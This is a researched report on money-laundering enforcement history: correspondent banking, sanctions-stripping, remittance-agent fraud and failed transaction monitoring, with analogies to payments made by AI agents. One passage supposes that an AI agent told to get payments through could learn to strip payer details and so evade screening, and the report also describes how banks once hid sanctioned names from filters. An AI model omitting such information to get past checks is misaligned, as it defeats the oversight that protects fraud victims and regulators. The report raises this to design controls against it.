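The Senate staff spent a year investigating, surveying 20 banks and reconstructing the histories of ten high-risk foreign banks. They found that US banks generally accepted any foreign bank that held a valid licence, and rarely asked whether it let other banks use its account. One offshore bank had let at least six shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere, use its US accounts. Several US banks learned from the investigators that they were moving money for banks they had never heard of.

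US banks usually examined a foreign bank's management, finances and reputation before lending to it, but they usually skipped this if the foreign bank only paid fees for transfers. This made commercial sense because a bank loses money on a bad borrower but earns fees from a launderer. The riskiest foreign banks seldom borrowed, so US banks examined them least.

Security Bank in Miami discovered by accident in May 2000 that ten gambling websites were telling customers to send it money, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Role of U.S. Correspondent Banking in International Money Laundering* (2001). The money was for British Trade and Commerce Bank, a Security Bank customer licensed in Dominica. No regulator had ever inspected that bank on site, and it had offered depositors as much as 79% a year.

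The staff found their examples by starting from US criminal and civil money laundering cases, so the report can't be used to estimate what share of correspondent accounts carried criminal money. It does support the narrower point Levin (2001) made to the subcommittee in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, that criminals who couldn't easily get access to a US bank directly could get it through a foreign bank.

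International Information Programs (2001) reported that February that Levin, who had led the investigation, had proposed banning accounts for shell banks and requiring more checks on offshore banks. Congress put both ideas into the Patriot Act later that year. Section 313 banned US accounts for foreign shell banks and required reasonable steps to stop them from gaining access through another bank's account. Section 312 required due diligence on foreign correspondent accounts. US banks had to find out who owned the riskier foreign banks and which other foreign banks, if any, held accounts with them.

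A correspondent bank has to judge whether a foreign bank's controls are good enough, and then it largely relies on them. Congress did not require the correspondent to identify every customer of the foreign bank.

### How banks hid sanctioned customers

Even a correspondent bank that knows nothing about a payer can compare the name in the payment message with a sanctions list. US banks used automatic filters to do this, and some European banks defeated the filters by removing the names from the messages.

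Credit Suisse altered payments involving Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries from as early as 1995 until 2006, according to the Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Agrees to Forfeit $536 Million*. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, said in its settlement with the bank that employees entered "Order of a Customer" or something similar where a message should have named an Iranian bank. They also forwarded messages from Iranian banks as if Credit Suisse had originated them, and deleted Iranian names, addresses, cities and telephone numbers from customers' payments.

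According to the Department of Justice, the bank knew that US filters would probably stop unaltered payments. In May 2003 a manager in charge of bank payments in Zurich objected to the alterations by e-mail, but they continued for about three more years.

Lloyds did much the same from 1995 until January 2007. Its employees called the process "repairing" or "stripping", according to the Department of Justice. The filters didn't expose it. OFAC first heard of the apparent violations in June 2007, after the Manhattan district attorney's office asked British regulators about payments related to Iran.

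These filters searched messages for forbidden names, so a message with no name passed. An honest bank that sent complete information was more likely to have a payment stopped than a dishonest one that left a field blank.

Some payment messages had no field for the payer's name. In a cover payment, the payer's bank sends two messages. One goes directly to the recipient's bank, announcing the payment and naming both customers. The other goes to the correspondent banks that move the dollars. Until 2009 this second message was usually an MT 202, a format that the messaging network SWIFT had designed for payments between banks, and it named only the banks. OFAC found that Credit Suisse had standard procedures for using cover payments to keep sanctioned parties out of the messages that reached the United States.

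In November 2009 SWIFT introduced the MT 202 COV, which repeats the details of the payer and recipient in the message to the correspondent. The correspondent could now screen the names if the sending bank was honest, but a dishonest bank could still enter a false name, or send an ordinary MT 202 and pretend the payment was its own.

### HSBC and Danske Bank

HSBC's American bank provided correspondent banking to HSBC Mexico but did not vet it because both belonged to the same group. In the statement of facts that HSBC accepted in December 2012 to avoid prosecution, it admitted that the American bank had done no due diligence on affiliates. The American bank had also put Mexico in its lowest risk category, so it did not automatically monitor most payments from there. As a result, it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. At least $881 million in drug money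 passed through the American bank, including money belonging to Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in forfeiture and penalties.

The Danske Bank case is more worrying because US banks did ask questions. In 2007 Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought an Estonian business that served many customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries. The Estonian branch kept its own computer system, which Danske's monitoring in Copenhagen did not cover, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated for Danske and reported in 2018 that about 10,000 non-resident customers had moved roughly €200 billion through the branch between 2007 and 2015. The investigators expected a large part of that money to be suspicious, though not all of it was criminal.

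The branch needed correspondent banks to make dollar payments. Its non-resident customers moved about $160 billion through US banks. One correspondent stopped serving the branch in 2013, but the branch kept its access to dollars through others. In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and admitted misleading US banks about the branch's customers and controls to keep its accounts with them. It agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

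The Patriot Act makes a correspondent ask about the other bank's controls, so its approach depends heavily on honest answers. A correspondent can check the payments it sees for contradictions, but in the Tallinn case the branch had the customer files.

### The travel rule

The travel rule requires each institution in a payment chain to pass on details of the payer, so that a later bank or an investigator can identify the payer and not only the previous bank. The US version dates from the 1990s and applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) adopted an international version in October 2001.

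FATF revised its travel rule in June 2025 (FATF, 2025). Cross-border person-to-person payments above $1,000 will have to carry standard information, including names, addresses and dates of birth. Financial institutions will also have to use tools against fraud and error, such as checks on the recipient's bank details. Countries have until the end of 2030 to comply, whereas FATF's changes usually take effect immediately, according to CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule*.

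Under the revised rule, the payment chain starts with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. If a principal gives a task to an AI assistant, which passes it to another AI agent, both steps happen before the chain starts. If a payment platform doesn't count as a financial institution, the chain may start at the platform's bank, with the platform as the payer. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements, which probably excludes much of what AI agents buy for consumers. Most payments on x402 are far too small to reach the threshold.

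FATF (2026) consulted on guidance for the revised rule from June 24 to August 21. In the explanatory memorandum, FATF asked how banks could screen names and monitor transactions when a system stores identity data centrally and puts only a reference to it in the payment message. The same question will arise if a payment message contains only a reference to a mandate stored by a platform.

The draft guidance also covers virtual account numbers. A company can give each customer a different number to pay into, while all the money goes into the company's single master account. This helps the company match payments to invoices, but it can also hide whose money it is and which bank holds it.

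The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, explained in its *Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation* (2026) that the bank with the master account often has no relationship with the people who use the virtual numbers, because the bank's customer hands the numbers out. The group asked FATF to make clear that the bank need only collect data about these people, not verify who they are. It also warned that older message standards such as ISO 8583, which card systems use, may have no room for the extra data.

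The Wolfsberg Group's members would benefit from a narrow duty, so its views on who should verify identities deserve some suspicion. Its technical point is more convincing. The letter also quotes the draft guidance as accepting that the rule places no direct duties on technical service providers or payment system operators. Such a company could therefore lose the identity data without itself breaking the rule.

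### Who lost their accounts

Large fines gave correspondents a reason to check foreign banks more carefully, or to drop them. Suppose an account for a small Caribbean bank earns its correspondent $50,000 a year and proper due diligence costs $75,000. The correspondent will close the account even if it thinks the Caribbean bank is honest. Dropping customers because they belong to a risky or expensive group is called de-risking.

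Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the global network of active correspondent banks shrank by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments through it grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Small countries were particularly exposed. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of Belize's nine banks still had correspondents offering a full range of services.

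Anti-money-laundering enforcement was only one cause. Bank mergers, higher capital requirements and low profits also made small accounts unattractive, and nobody has separated these effects well.

FATF opposes de-risking, in which banks cut off entire classes of customers. It repeated this position in its statement on countries under increased monitoring after each of its three meetings in 2026, according to *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. But the bank, not FATF, has to pay any fine if it keeps a customer that turns out to be laundering money.

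De-risking can also make monitoring harder. A foreign bank that loses its account in New York still has customers who need dollars, so it may start using another foreign bank's account. Its payments still reach New York, but the extra bank hides who sent them.

### The same chain with AI agents

Suppose the tile importer asks its AI assistant for freight rates. The assistant hires a sub-agent, another AI agent that specialises in shipping data. The sub-agent buys the data through a payment platform, which pools its customers' money in one bank account.

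| Party | Closest match in banking | What it sees | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Customer of a nested bank | Its own request and the final bill | Which sub-agent acted and whom it paid |
| AI assistant | Nested bank | The request and the sub-agent's reply | Who runs the sub-agent and who owns the seller |
| Sub-agent | Another nested bank | Its task, its budget and the seller's offer | The principal's name and purpose |
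| Payment platform | Foreign bank with a US account | Its account holder, the payee and the amount | The original request, and the principal if the sub-agent's operator holds the account |
| Bank | Correspondent bank | The platform and its payments | The principals, unless the platform names them |

Most of these gaps disappear if the assistant pays the seller directly with the importer's own card, because the bank that issued the card knows the importer. They matter when platforms pool money or when sub-agents pay from their own accounts.

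In those cases, platforms will probably vouch for principals whom the banks can't see. The Wolfsberg Group's letter shows that large banks already want this arrangement for virtual accounts. A bank that only processes payments for a platform has the same incentive as the US banks had in 2001, because it earns fees and has no loan at risk. If this prediction is right, most banks that hold pooled accounts for AI-agent platforms at the end of 2029 will rely on the platforms' identity checks, perhaps testing a sample of them, rather than verify each principal themselves.

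The worst failure would then resemble Danske's, with a platform exaggerating its checks to keep its bank account. A supervisor could inspect the platform directly, but only if the platform is subject to anti-money-laundering rules. The law could also make platforms responsible for the AI agents they admit, much as money transfer companies became responsible for their remittance agents. Banks will probably drop small platforms first, as they did with small foreign banks, and some of those platforms will then reach the banking system through larger ones.

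Identity data will also go missing between systems, mostly by accident. A principal's permission may start as a mandate in one company's format, become an entry in a platform's database and end as a bank message with no field for the principal or the AI agent. The MT 202 message had this defect for years before SWIFT fixed it, and that fix involved only one network and one message type.

AI agents may also omit payer information deliberately. An agent instructed to get payments through could learn what Credit Suisse's employees knew, that payment messages with less information meet fewer objections, even if no one had asked it to evade sanctions. Platforms can prevent this fairly easily by filling in the identity fields themselves and preventing the agent from editing them.

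A supervisor could test the prediction about lost data by sampling payments in 2029 that passed through a sub-agent and a pooled account, and asking the bank to identify the principals from its own records. The prediction fails if the bank can usually identify them.

The comparison with correspondent banking is weakest on signatures. A principal can sign a mandate with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature by machine. The check fails if even one character of the mandate has changed. If US banks had required payers to sign their payment details, Credit Suisse could not have replaced a name with "Order of a Customer" without invalidating the signature, and a US bank could have detected the change without having to trust Credit Suisse. Software can also check very large numbers of signatures, so a bank could not argue, as a Bank of New York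 manager did, that there were too many payments to review.

Automated checking matters more for AI agents than it would have for foreign banks. A correspondent bank could spend weeks examining a foreign bank before opening an account, whereas an AI assistant may hire a sub-agent for one purchase and never use it again.

A platform could still drop the signed mandate, so banks would have to refuse payments that arrive without one. If they do, signatures could largely solve the problem of lost data. They help much less with vouching. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key approved the text, but somebody still has to establish whose key it is. For AI agents, the platform will usually do this. Danske could have put a valid signature on every false answer it gave its US correspondents.

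## Companies made to answer for remittance agents and payment processors, 2008 to 2018

MoneyGram and Western Union sell most of their money transfers through businesses they don't own, such as convenience stores, post offices and phone-card shops. These businesses, called remittance agents, take in or pay out transfers for the company, their principal. Between 2012 and 2018, US authorities made both companies pay for frauds committed through their remittance agents. A platform that lets other people's AI agents spend money could be in a similar position.

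### Paid by volume

In February 2012 a caller falsely told a 96-year-old man in Pennsylvania that his grandson was under arrest abroad and needed bail. The man sent two Western Union transfers of $2,400 each. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) with Western Union describes a dozen such victims, several in their eighties or nineties.

The fraudsters needed somebody to pay out the cash without recording who collected it. Complicit remittance agents entered false names, addresses and document numbers into the company's system and kept a share of the money. The company also paid them a commission on each transfer and sometimes a bonus for volume.

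MoneyGram kept rewarding James Ugoh, a remittance agent in Toronto, despite fraud complaints about his shop, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2012) with the company. In August 2004 a MoneyGram manager noticed that Ugoh's shop had an unusually high number of complaints. The company authorised him to open two more shops that month. It sponsored a party in his honour in 2005 and paid him a $70,000 bonus in 2006 for signing with it again. In July 2007 his original shop won an award as a top performer and also ranked first on MoneyGram's internal fraud list. The next month the company raised his commission and backdated the increase.

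Ugoh controlled twelve outlets when they closed during police searches in February 2009. By then, customers had reported losing $3.3 million through them. The outlets had received $27.8 million from the United States since 2005, and Ugoh said nearly all of it came from fraud. If he was right, the complaints covered only about an eighth of the stolen money.

### What the companies' own data showed

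Both companies took complaints by telephone and recorded which outlet had paid each transfer, so the bad outlets were easy to find. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says that 137 of Western Union's 17,710 locations in Mexico, less than 1%, accounted for more than 80% of the fraud reported there in 2012.

In March 2007 MoneyGram's fraud department proposed dropping any remittance agent with 15 complaints in three months, 20 in six months or 40 in a year. The sales department never approved the rule. In late 2008 the department accepted a weaker rule that applied only to a remittance agent with more than 1% of all complaints worldwide, or about 270 a year. Such a threshold rises as fraud rises, and fewer than a hundred remittance agents can exceed it at once, however many are criminals. Between 2004 and 2009, 264 MoneyGram remittance agents in the United States and Canada had more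 than 50 complaints each.

The fraud department also asked to close 32 Canadian outlets that the company's anti-money-laundering director called "the worst of the worst", but executives kept them all open. The director refused to send auditors to some outlets because they were "criminal operations" and the auditors might get hurt.

In 2004, a Western Union employee drafted a rule that would have suspended any outlet with 15 fraud complaints in 120 days. The company didn't adopt it. The Justice Department calculated that the rule could have led to suspensions at more than 2,000 outlets and stopped $174 million in reported losses. One London outlet appeared on more than 73 internal fraud reports and in mid-2010 paid out more reported fraud than any other in the world. It was still a Western Union outlet when the company settled in January 2017.

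The companies kept these outlets because the outlets made them money. Sales staff, whose pay often depended on the remittance agents' performance, fought suspensions and usually won. When Western Union's compliance staff recommended suspending or terminating two London outlets, a colleague warned of "a huge financial loss". The chief compliance officer supported a 2008 plan to find complicit outlets but raised concerns about its cost, observing that "the more we look" the "more we find".

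Sales staff could fairly have objected that a busy shop will collect more complaints than a quiet one even if both are honest, so a fixed number of complaints is a crude test. In 2011 Western Union agreed with the FTC to use a rate instead. It would immediately suspend any outlet in Britain, Jamaica or Nigeria if reported frauds made up at least 5% of its payouts in a 30-day period.

Western Union then avoided the rule in Britain. Most complaints came from Americans, so it stopped certain outlets from paying transfers sent from the United States. These outlets kept paying transfers from everywhere else, but their complaint rates fell below the trigger. An employee objected that people around the world were still losing money but that the company had data only on the American transfers. Western Union told the FTC about the arrangement a year later.

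Suspicious activity reports didn't expose the remittance agents either. A vitamin shop in California sent more than $310 million to China through Western Union in five years, about half of it in structured payments. Western Union filed over 11,000 reports about transactions there without naming the shop or its owner as a suspect. MoneyGram sometimes named the fraud victim as the likely wrongdoer in its reports, and the staff who filed them had no access to the complaint database.

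### What the settlements required

MoneyGram forfeited $100 million in 2012. The Justice Department's *Moneygram International Inc. Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Wire Fraud Violations* says the company had regularly sided with its sales department in disputes with its fraud department. Western Union forfeited $586 million in 2017, a record for a money transfer business, according to the Justice Department's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million*.

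Both agreements tried to change the incentives. An executive who failed a compliance review would get no bonus that year. Sales staff could still persuade a company to keep a remittance agent, but every 90 days the company had to tell prosecutors which recommendations to suspend or terminate agents it had rejected, and why. Western Union also had to set up a "Know Your Agent" programme, a name that companies now use for proposed checks on AI agents.

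These requirements did not work quickly. In 2018 MoneyGram admitted breaching its agreement and forfeited another $125 million, according to the Justice Department's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*. The FTC (2018) told a court that a new system for blocking suspected frauds had malfunctioned from April 2015 to October 2016. MoneyGram processed at least $125 million in fraudulent transfers in that time. Finextra's *MoneyGram pays $125 million to settle global fraud allegations* quotes the FTC as alleging that the company disciplined small shops but treated large chains differently, even though up to half the transfer activity at some locations of one chain was fraudulent.

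Closing an outlet also reduced fraud less than it seemed to. After a wave of British closures in early 2010, Western Union's compliance staff found that the fraud had moved to nearby outlets. MoneyGram had taken on remittance agents that Western Union had dropped for fraud, according to an FTC complaint reported by Courthouse News.

In 2004 FinCEN told money transfer companies to vet their foreign remittance agents, monitor the transfers, and correct or terminate any agent that posed an unacceptable risk. FinCEN's *Guidance on Existing AML Program Rule Compliance Obligations for MSB Principals* (2016) restated the duty for remittance agents generally. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the risks a company should weigh include whether an agent's owners have suspected criminal links and whether the agent follows its own anti-money-laundering programme. Orrick's *FinCEN Highlights Existing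 AML Program Obligations on MSB Principal-Agent Relationships* (2016) notes that neither the company nor its agent can escape liability by pointing to a contract that makes the other responsible.

### Wachovia and its payment processors

Wachovia, then one of the largest US banks, had faced a version of this problem earlier. It held accounts for payment processors, which collect money on behalf of merchants. Some of the merchants were telemarketers who tricked people, many of them elderly, into giving out their bank account numbers. The processors then printed unsigned cheques drawn on the victims' accounts and deposited them at Wachovia.

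Although Wachovia couldn't monitor the telephone calls, it could see how many cheques were returned. Cheques came back when victims noticed strange withdrawals and asked for them to be reversed, and some of the customers depositing these cheques had tens of per cent of them returned. Wachovia continued to earn fees from the accounts. In April 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ordered it to set aside up to $125 million for victims and pay about $19 million in penalties and contributions to consumer education. A revised order that December required the bank to send about $150 million directly to more than 740,000 people.

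A return rate is harder to manipulate than a company's own complaint count because it comes from the victims' banks. A processor's bank can also see the rate even if it knows nothing about the merchants the processor serves.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department set out to apply the Wachovia lesson widely through an initiative called Operation Choke Point. It sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors, on the theory that fraudulent merchants can't survive without access to the payment system. It relied on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a bank and requires a lower standard of proof than a criminal case.

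The first bank to settle, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, had let a processor move about $2.4 billion for roughly $850,000 in fees. It paid $1.2 million in January 2014. Prosecutors alleged the bank had ignored very high return rates, many on payments to internet payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans.

Critics said the government was using banks to destroy lawful businesses it disliked. Their best evidence was a list of merchant types that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, associated with high risk. The list included payday lenders and sellers of guns, tobacco and pornography alongside outright scams. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee published an internal Justice Department memo in which officials recognised that banks might drop lawful lenders and concluded that this should not change the plan. Banks had reason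 to close such accounts without being ordered to, because a subpoena could cost more than the account earned.

Defenders answered that the subpoenas followed evidence of fraud and that banks decided for themselves which customers to drop. The Justice Department's internal ethics office found in 2015 that the department's lawyers had not targeted lawful businesses. The FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation inconsequential but found that some officials had let their dislike of payday lending influence their work. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

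Each side had a good case against a different part of the policy. A bank that sees 30% of a customer's payments returned has a specific reason to investigate that customer, but a list of unpopular trades gives it a reason to drop people who have done nothing wrong. FinCEN objected to the same kind of de-risking when banks refused money transfer companies as a class. Banks deciding how to handle AI agents face the same choice between monitoring which platforms generate disputes and shutting out all of them.

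### Who is in MoneyGram's position

MoneyGram decided which remittance agents could use its system, received the complaints about all of them, and could cut any agent off. With AI agents, several parties may share those powers.

| Party | What it controls | What it can learn | US anti-money-laundering duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction and budget | The result, and the log if they read it | No programme required, but criminal and sanctions law apply |
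| Business that deploys the AI agent | Tools, permissions and limits | Instructions and its own customers' complaints | Only if it is an obliged firm for some other reason or moves customers' money |
| Model developer | The model's training and access to it | Often the text sent to the model, seldom the payment's fate | None merely for developing a model |
| Wallet provider | Payments, if it holds the keys | Payer, payee and amount | Usually, if it holds customers' money |
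| Platform | Which AI agents it admits | Complaints about many AI agents | Depends on whether it takes in and passes on money |

The wallet provider and the platform are most like MoneyGram. One company may fill both roles, and then the comparison is nearly exact. The model developer is less similar because it might notice an AI agent planning something odd, but it wouldn't normally hear from the victim.

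If different companies fill the roles, they may all lack a complaint database like MoneyGram's. A victim might complain to a bank, which contacts a card network, and the platform that admitted the AI agent might never learn of the complaint.

Some parts of the duty to vet, watch and suspend would carry over to AI agents better than others. Suspension is technically easy, and software can apply a rule such as 15 complaints in 120 days without the sales department's approval, although someone at the company still sets the threshold. Complaint rates will work for large thefts but poorly for tiny ones, because people rarely report losing 14 cents. Vetting has to cover the people who run an AI agent, because they can replace the software in minutes. Western Union had this problem even with shops. It suspended four outlets in Peru in April 2012 but let their owner open a new one nine months later.

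### When a platform becomes a money transmitter

Under FinCEN's rules, a money transmitter is a person who accepts money, or something that substitutes for money, from one person and transmits it to another person or place.

Suppose the tile importer's AI agent wants to buy freight data for $32. If the platform only passes the importer's card details to the seller, it never accepts the $32 and probably isn't a money transmitter. If the importer instead deposits $500 with the platform and the platform pays sellers from it, the platform accepts and transmits money, so it has to register unless an exemption applies.

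One federal exemption covers payment processors, but it requires an agreement with the seller and a settlement system open only to regulated financial institutions. A platform that works for buyers and lets their AI agents shop anywhere often has no agreement with the seller, and a public blockchain isn't limited to regulated institutions. Another exemption covers a business that moves money only as part of selling its own goods or services, so a platform could buy the data itself and resell it to the importer. State licensing laws have their own tests, and a platform that is exempt under federal law can still need state licences.

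An AI agent can't take on these duties. The rules apply to a "person", which they define to include individuals, companies and anything else the law recognises as a legal personality, and software is none of these. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that under current US law an AI wallet can't own property or bear liability, so courts have to attribute its transactions to someone else. A court could order a company to switch off an AI agent, but it couldn't convict or fine the agent.

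### The case that existing law is enough

There is always a person behind the software, and the law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. A criminal who gives a courier a sealed bag of stolen cash is guilty even if the courier is innocent. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had carried it out personally, so using an AI agent gives a launderer no defence.

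Enforcement also doesn't depend on catching each payment. Prosecutors charged MoneyGram and Western Union with aiding fraud and with wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. The second charge required proof about the company's controls, but not about what an executive knew of any particular victim's payment. FinCEN can also fine firms subject to anti-money-laundering rules for negligence, although the amounts are small.

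Sanctions penalties can apply without any proof of knowledge, and a court can order the forfeiture of criminal money without convicting whoever holds it. Making AI agents legally responsible might even weaken enforcement, since a company could place the blame on software that owns nothing. (Who should refund a defrauded customer is a separate question.)

### The case that it fails when nobody knew

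Suppose the importer tells its AI agent to earn money from an idle account. The AI agent accepts an advertised offer of an 8% commission to receive payments and send them on. The money comes from fraud, and the importer never reads the AI agent's log.

The main US money laundering offence requires the defendant to know that the money came from some form of crime. In Britain suspicion is enough, but the importer didn't suspect anything either. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed it was highly probable that the money came from crime and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to read a log because it is long and dull doesn't meet that test.

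The AI agent's log might contain a line noting that the offer looks like laundering. The law is unsettled on whether a court would treat that line, if nobody read it, as something the importer knew. The Bank of New England ruling let courts pool what a company's employees know, but it concerned human employees. The leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, and a tool has no knowledge to pass on.

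Newer corporate offences have the same limit. Britain made large organisations liable in 2025 for failing to prevent fraud by people who act for them, but somebody must first commit the fraud.

This gap is real but narrower than it looks. Laundering requires criminal money, so in the importer's case a fraudster still committed the original crime. But the fraudster may be abroad and anonymous, which is a large part of why governments police the people who move the money. If the wallet provider is an obliged firm, it also has to look for such payments, whatever the importer knew. The gap is worst when the principal is unaware of the crime and the wallet is self-held, because then no company on the paying side has to look for them.

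Complaints also put a company on notice. After 1,733 of them, MoneyGram could not plausibly say it knew nothing about Ugoh. But a platform that never collects complaints never acquires the knowledge that would make it liable. Requiring platforms to collect complaints and link each one to an AI agent and its principal would close more of this gap than a new laundering offence would.

Logs need the same treatment. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked new customers for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the AI agents' actions had been recorded but that staff couldn't match the records to the customers' cases.

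### What officials said in autumn 2026

So far, officials have mostly asked questions. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 2, lawmakers pressed Circle, the issuer of USDC, on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert, whose company sells a programmable payment system that runs around the clock, told them that AI agents need such systems.

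PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on November 16, financial officials in different parts of the world raised concerns about how to keep institutions accountable for the AI agents they deploy and how an institution can tell whether a customer's AI agent has authority to move money. The first concern fits the duty that MoneyGram and Western Union ended up with. The second is new, because a remittance agent had a contract with its principal that both sides could produce.

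In April, American bank supervisors issued revised guidance on managing the risks of models. According to Guda and colleagues, the guidance excludes AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to banks' general risk management. Banks' anti-money-laundering duties still apply, but each bank must work out for itself how to control an AI agent adequately.

Prosecutors will probably work around the knowledge problem as they did with the money transfer companies. The first large US settlement over criminal payments by AI agents is therefore likely to be with a wallet provider or platform. Prosecutors would charge it with running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme and rely heavily on warnings from its own staff or customers. This prediction is wrong if the first such settlement is with a model developer, or with a company that had received no warnings.

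## Automated channels that outran their monitoring, 2012 to 2024

Victims telephoned MoneyGram and Western Union to complain. Money laundering rarely produces a complaint, because the customer wants the payment to go through, so banks depend on software to detect suspicious payments. Between 2012 and 2024, that software missed enormous sums at four large banks. At three of them, faults went unfixed for years. The fourth, TD Bank, had deliberately excluded most of its payments from monitoring.

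### From a payment to a report

Transaction monitoring usually starts with fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert when a personal account receives more than $9,000 in cash in a day. Rules are easy to explain to a regulator, but they catch only patterns that somebody thought of in advance.

A baseline is a record of normal activity, and monitoring software raises an alert when an account departs from it. NatWest, a large British bank, had a baseline rule called the Security Blanket, which compared each account's activity with a historical profile of all accounts on the system. Baselines can catch tricks that nobody has written a specific rule for. But they measure how unusual a payment is, and many unusual payments are lawful.

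Network analysis examines the links between accounts. In one chain that NatWest noticed in 2015, a gold dealer paid about £387,000 to a supplier of wigs and hair extensions. The money then went to a pub business and on to money transfer companies. Each payment might look ordinary by itself, but it is hard to see why these businesses would pay each other in that order.

People then review the alerts. The agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) describe a typical arrangement. Employees could raise alerts in addition to those the software generated. Analysts investigated the alerts and passed the worrying ones to senior analysts, who decided whether to file a suspicion report. A separate team considered whether to keep the customer.

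Between 2012 and 2017 the bank handled about 234,000 alerts and filed more than 44,000 reports, roughly one for every five alerts. A report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, so this ratio isn't directly comparable to the earlier false-alarm calculation, though it looks far better. The figures also leave out payments that should have raised an alert but didn't.

### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

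In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced five machines that counted cash and credited it to an account instantly. The account holder could immediately send the money abroad. People could deposit cash anonymously at any hour, with no daily limit. The machines took A$868,825 in their first month, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018). The bank had 805 machines in May 2017, and they took about A$1.7 billion that month, nearly 2,000 times as much.

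The bank's own rules required it to assess the laundering risk of any new service before launch. Staff who prepared such assessments worked on the project, but nobody did one, and the bank did not notice. It did set up software to automatically report cash deposits of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. The software found these deposits by searching for the two transaction codes that the machines used for cash.

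In June 2012 the bank found that some deposits produced an error message in customers' online banking. It fixed this in November by giving certain cash deposits a third code, but nobody added the new code to the search, so for nearly three years the bank failed to report about 95% of the machines' large deposits on time. The 53,506 late reports covered deposits worth A$624.7 million. They made up only 2.3% of the bank's large-cash reports for the period, which may be why the shortfall didn't stand out in the totals.

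AUSTRAC found the gap in August 2015. A suspicion report from the bank mentioned two large deposits, and AUSTRAC could not find the matching cash reports.

A second fault began in October 2012, when the bank merged data from two systems and left a field blank for 778,370 accounts. The account monitoring rules depended on this field, which showed whether an account was personal or commercial. Some of these accounts went without their intended monitoring for all of the next three years and others for part of that time, and nobody knows how many transactions the bank missed. The bank discovered the error in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to restore monitoring on every account.

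Alerts that did work had less effect than they should have. The bank misunderstood the law and didn't report suspicious activity if it had reported similar activity on the same account within the previous three months. It also gave customers it suspected 30 days' notice before closing their accounts, and in 20 cases the laundering continued during that period.

By July 2015 the bank had evidence that criminal syndicates were laundering several million dollars through the machines. In December 2015 AUSTRAC warned banks about anonymous deposits without daily limits. Yet in July 2016 the bank rated the remaining risk as low, noting that it was successfully identifying and reporting suspicious deposits, although those reports could cover only what its monitoring had caught. The bank introduced its first daily limits in November 2017, three months after AUSTRAC sued, and added a general limit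 of A$10,000 per account in April 2018.

The court accepted that the bank had not broken the law deliberately and approved a penalty of A$700 million. *AUSTRAC and CBA agree on A$700 million penalty* (Hamblin, 2018) gives the equivalent as US$537 million.

### Westpac's unreported transfers

Australian banks must also report international transfer instructions, however small. In 2019 AUSTRAC (2019) accused Westpac, another of the country's largest banks, of failing to report millions of them. Westpac later admitted reporting 19.5 million late. They were worth more than A$11 billion, or about US$7.8 billion according to the Library of Congress (2020), an average of roughly A$560 each.

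The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020) found that Westpac's checks were especially weak for payments outside the SWIFT messaging network. Under one arrangement, foreign banks used Westpac's infrastructure to reach the Australian clearing network for small payments. Between November 2013 and September 2018, Westpac failed to report more than 72% of its incoming international payment instructions.

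Westpac had several chances to notice that it was not reporting some transfers. AUSTRAC asked about its reporting in 2013 and recommended a review of unreported payments, but the review missed the problem. In June 2014 internal auditors found that the bank did not fully understand its reporting process, but they closed the issue in January 2016 after managers had taken some action. In May 2017 employees realised that Westpac was not reporting transfers for one foreign bank, and in August another employee found the same problem with a second. Senior management didn't hear about either discovery. The officer responsible for money laundering reports learned of the problem in May 2018, and Westpac reported it to AUSTRAC in August.

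Very few of these transfers may have been criminal. Consultants later examined unreported transfers involving several of the institutions, and Westpac filed only four suspicion reports as a result. But the delay itself caused some harm, because more than 5.7 million of the late reports, covering A$2.9 billion, arrived too late for the tax office to correct the related tax returns. Police also use such records to trace money that did not look suspicious when it was transferred.

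The case also shows why a bank shouldn't ignore small payments, which the court warned are not always low-risk. Westpac failed to properly monitor 262 customers whose account activity matched known signs of paying for child sexual abuse material. Some had used LitePay, an international transfer product that Westpac closed in 2019.

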